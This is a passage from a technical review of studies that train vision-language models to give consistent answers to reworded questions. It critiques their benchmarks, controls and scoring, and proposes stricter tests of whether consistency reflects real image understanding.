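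V*Bench is a separate test of visual reasoning, so its scores show whether the training carried over. Ordinary supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce the supplied answers, gave the highest consistency of these runs but lowered V*Bench accuracy by almost 7 points. So consistency on the trained kind of question doesn't predict better performance elsewhere. ConVLM gained about 16 points on V*Bench, but reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples from a different dataset raised the score by 11, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the paired questions.

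The experiments also don't isolate the effect of rewarding consistency. In the run that Jing and colleagues label as lacking the consistency reward, they only lowered the reward's weight from 0.5 to 0.3. The run with the consistency reward alone still used GPT-4.1's answers, because two answers count as consistent if both are right or both are wrong.

The starting score suggests that some of the gain has little to do with understanding. Most of the paired questions have two options, so a model that flipped a coin for each would score about 50% on consistency. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 41.9% before training. A model that answers yes/no questions well but often gives its choice between "optionA" and "optionB" in the wrong form could score this low, because the scoring matches strings. In that case, training would have taught it the expected format, which is consistent with the account that flips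 come from a fault between knowing and answering. Jing and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two kinds of question, which would show whether this happened, and they didn't test ConVLM without the image.

### What a training result has to show

A gain in understanding should carry over to wordings the training didn't cover. The chest X-ray studies tested models on data from new hospitals, but a stricter test would also hold out a whole type of paraphrase, for example by training on synonyms and testing on changes of framing. If the benefit stopped at synonyms, the model would have learned some word pairs rather than a general way to recognise when two wordings ask the same question.

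A model trained for stability must still change its answer when the meaning of a question changes. A loss that rewards giving the same answer to similar-looking questions could teach a model to overlook the difference between "longer" and "shorter", or between "a fracture" and "any sign of a fracture". None of these studies reports how a trained model handles questions whose meaning has been reversed. Researchers could test this in general-purpose models with the antonym questions that Schmalfuss and colleagues released.

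A test of whether a model uses the image has to work even when the model's default answer is correct. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest, but haven't tried, a loss that rewards agreement only when the answer differs from the text-only one. This could backfire, because a model that reads X-rays perfectly but says no when it has no image would earn the reward only on X-rays that show the finding, and might learn to report findings that aren't there. Pairing each question with two images that have opposite answers avoids this problem, because the model gets credit for both the yes and the no.

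Finally, the gain has to exceed what simpler methods achieve. Adaptation at test time has to beat a majority vote over the same wordings, and methods that address the order of image and question have to beat putting the image first. ConVLM needs to be compared with a run that uses the same paired questions but no reward for agreement. If the reward still improved accuracy on new images, new wordings and reversed questions, and the trained model's answers changed to match when the image changed, the result would be hard to explain without some improvement in understanding.
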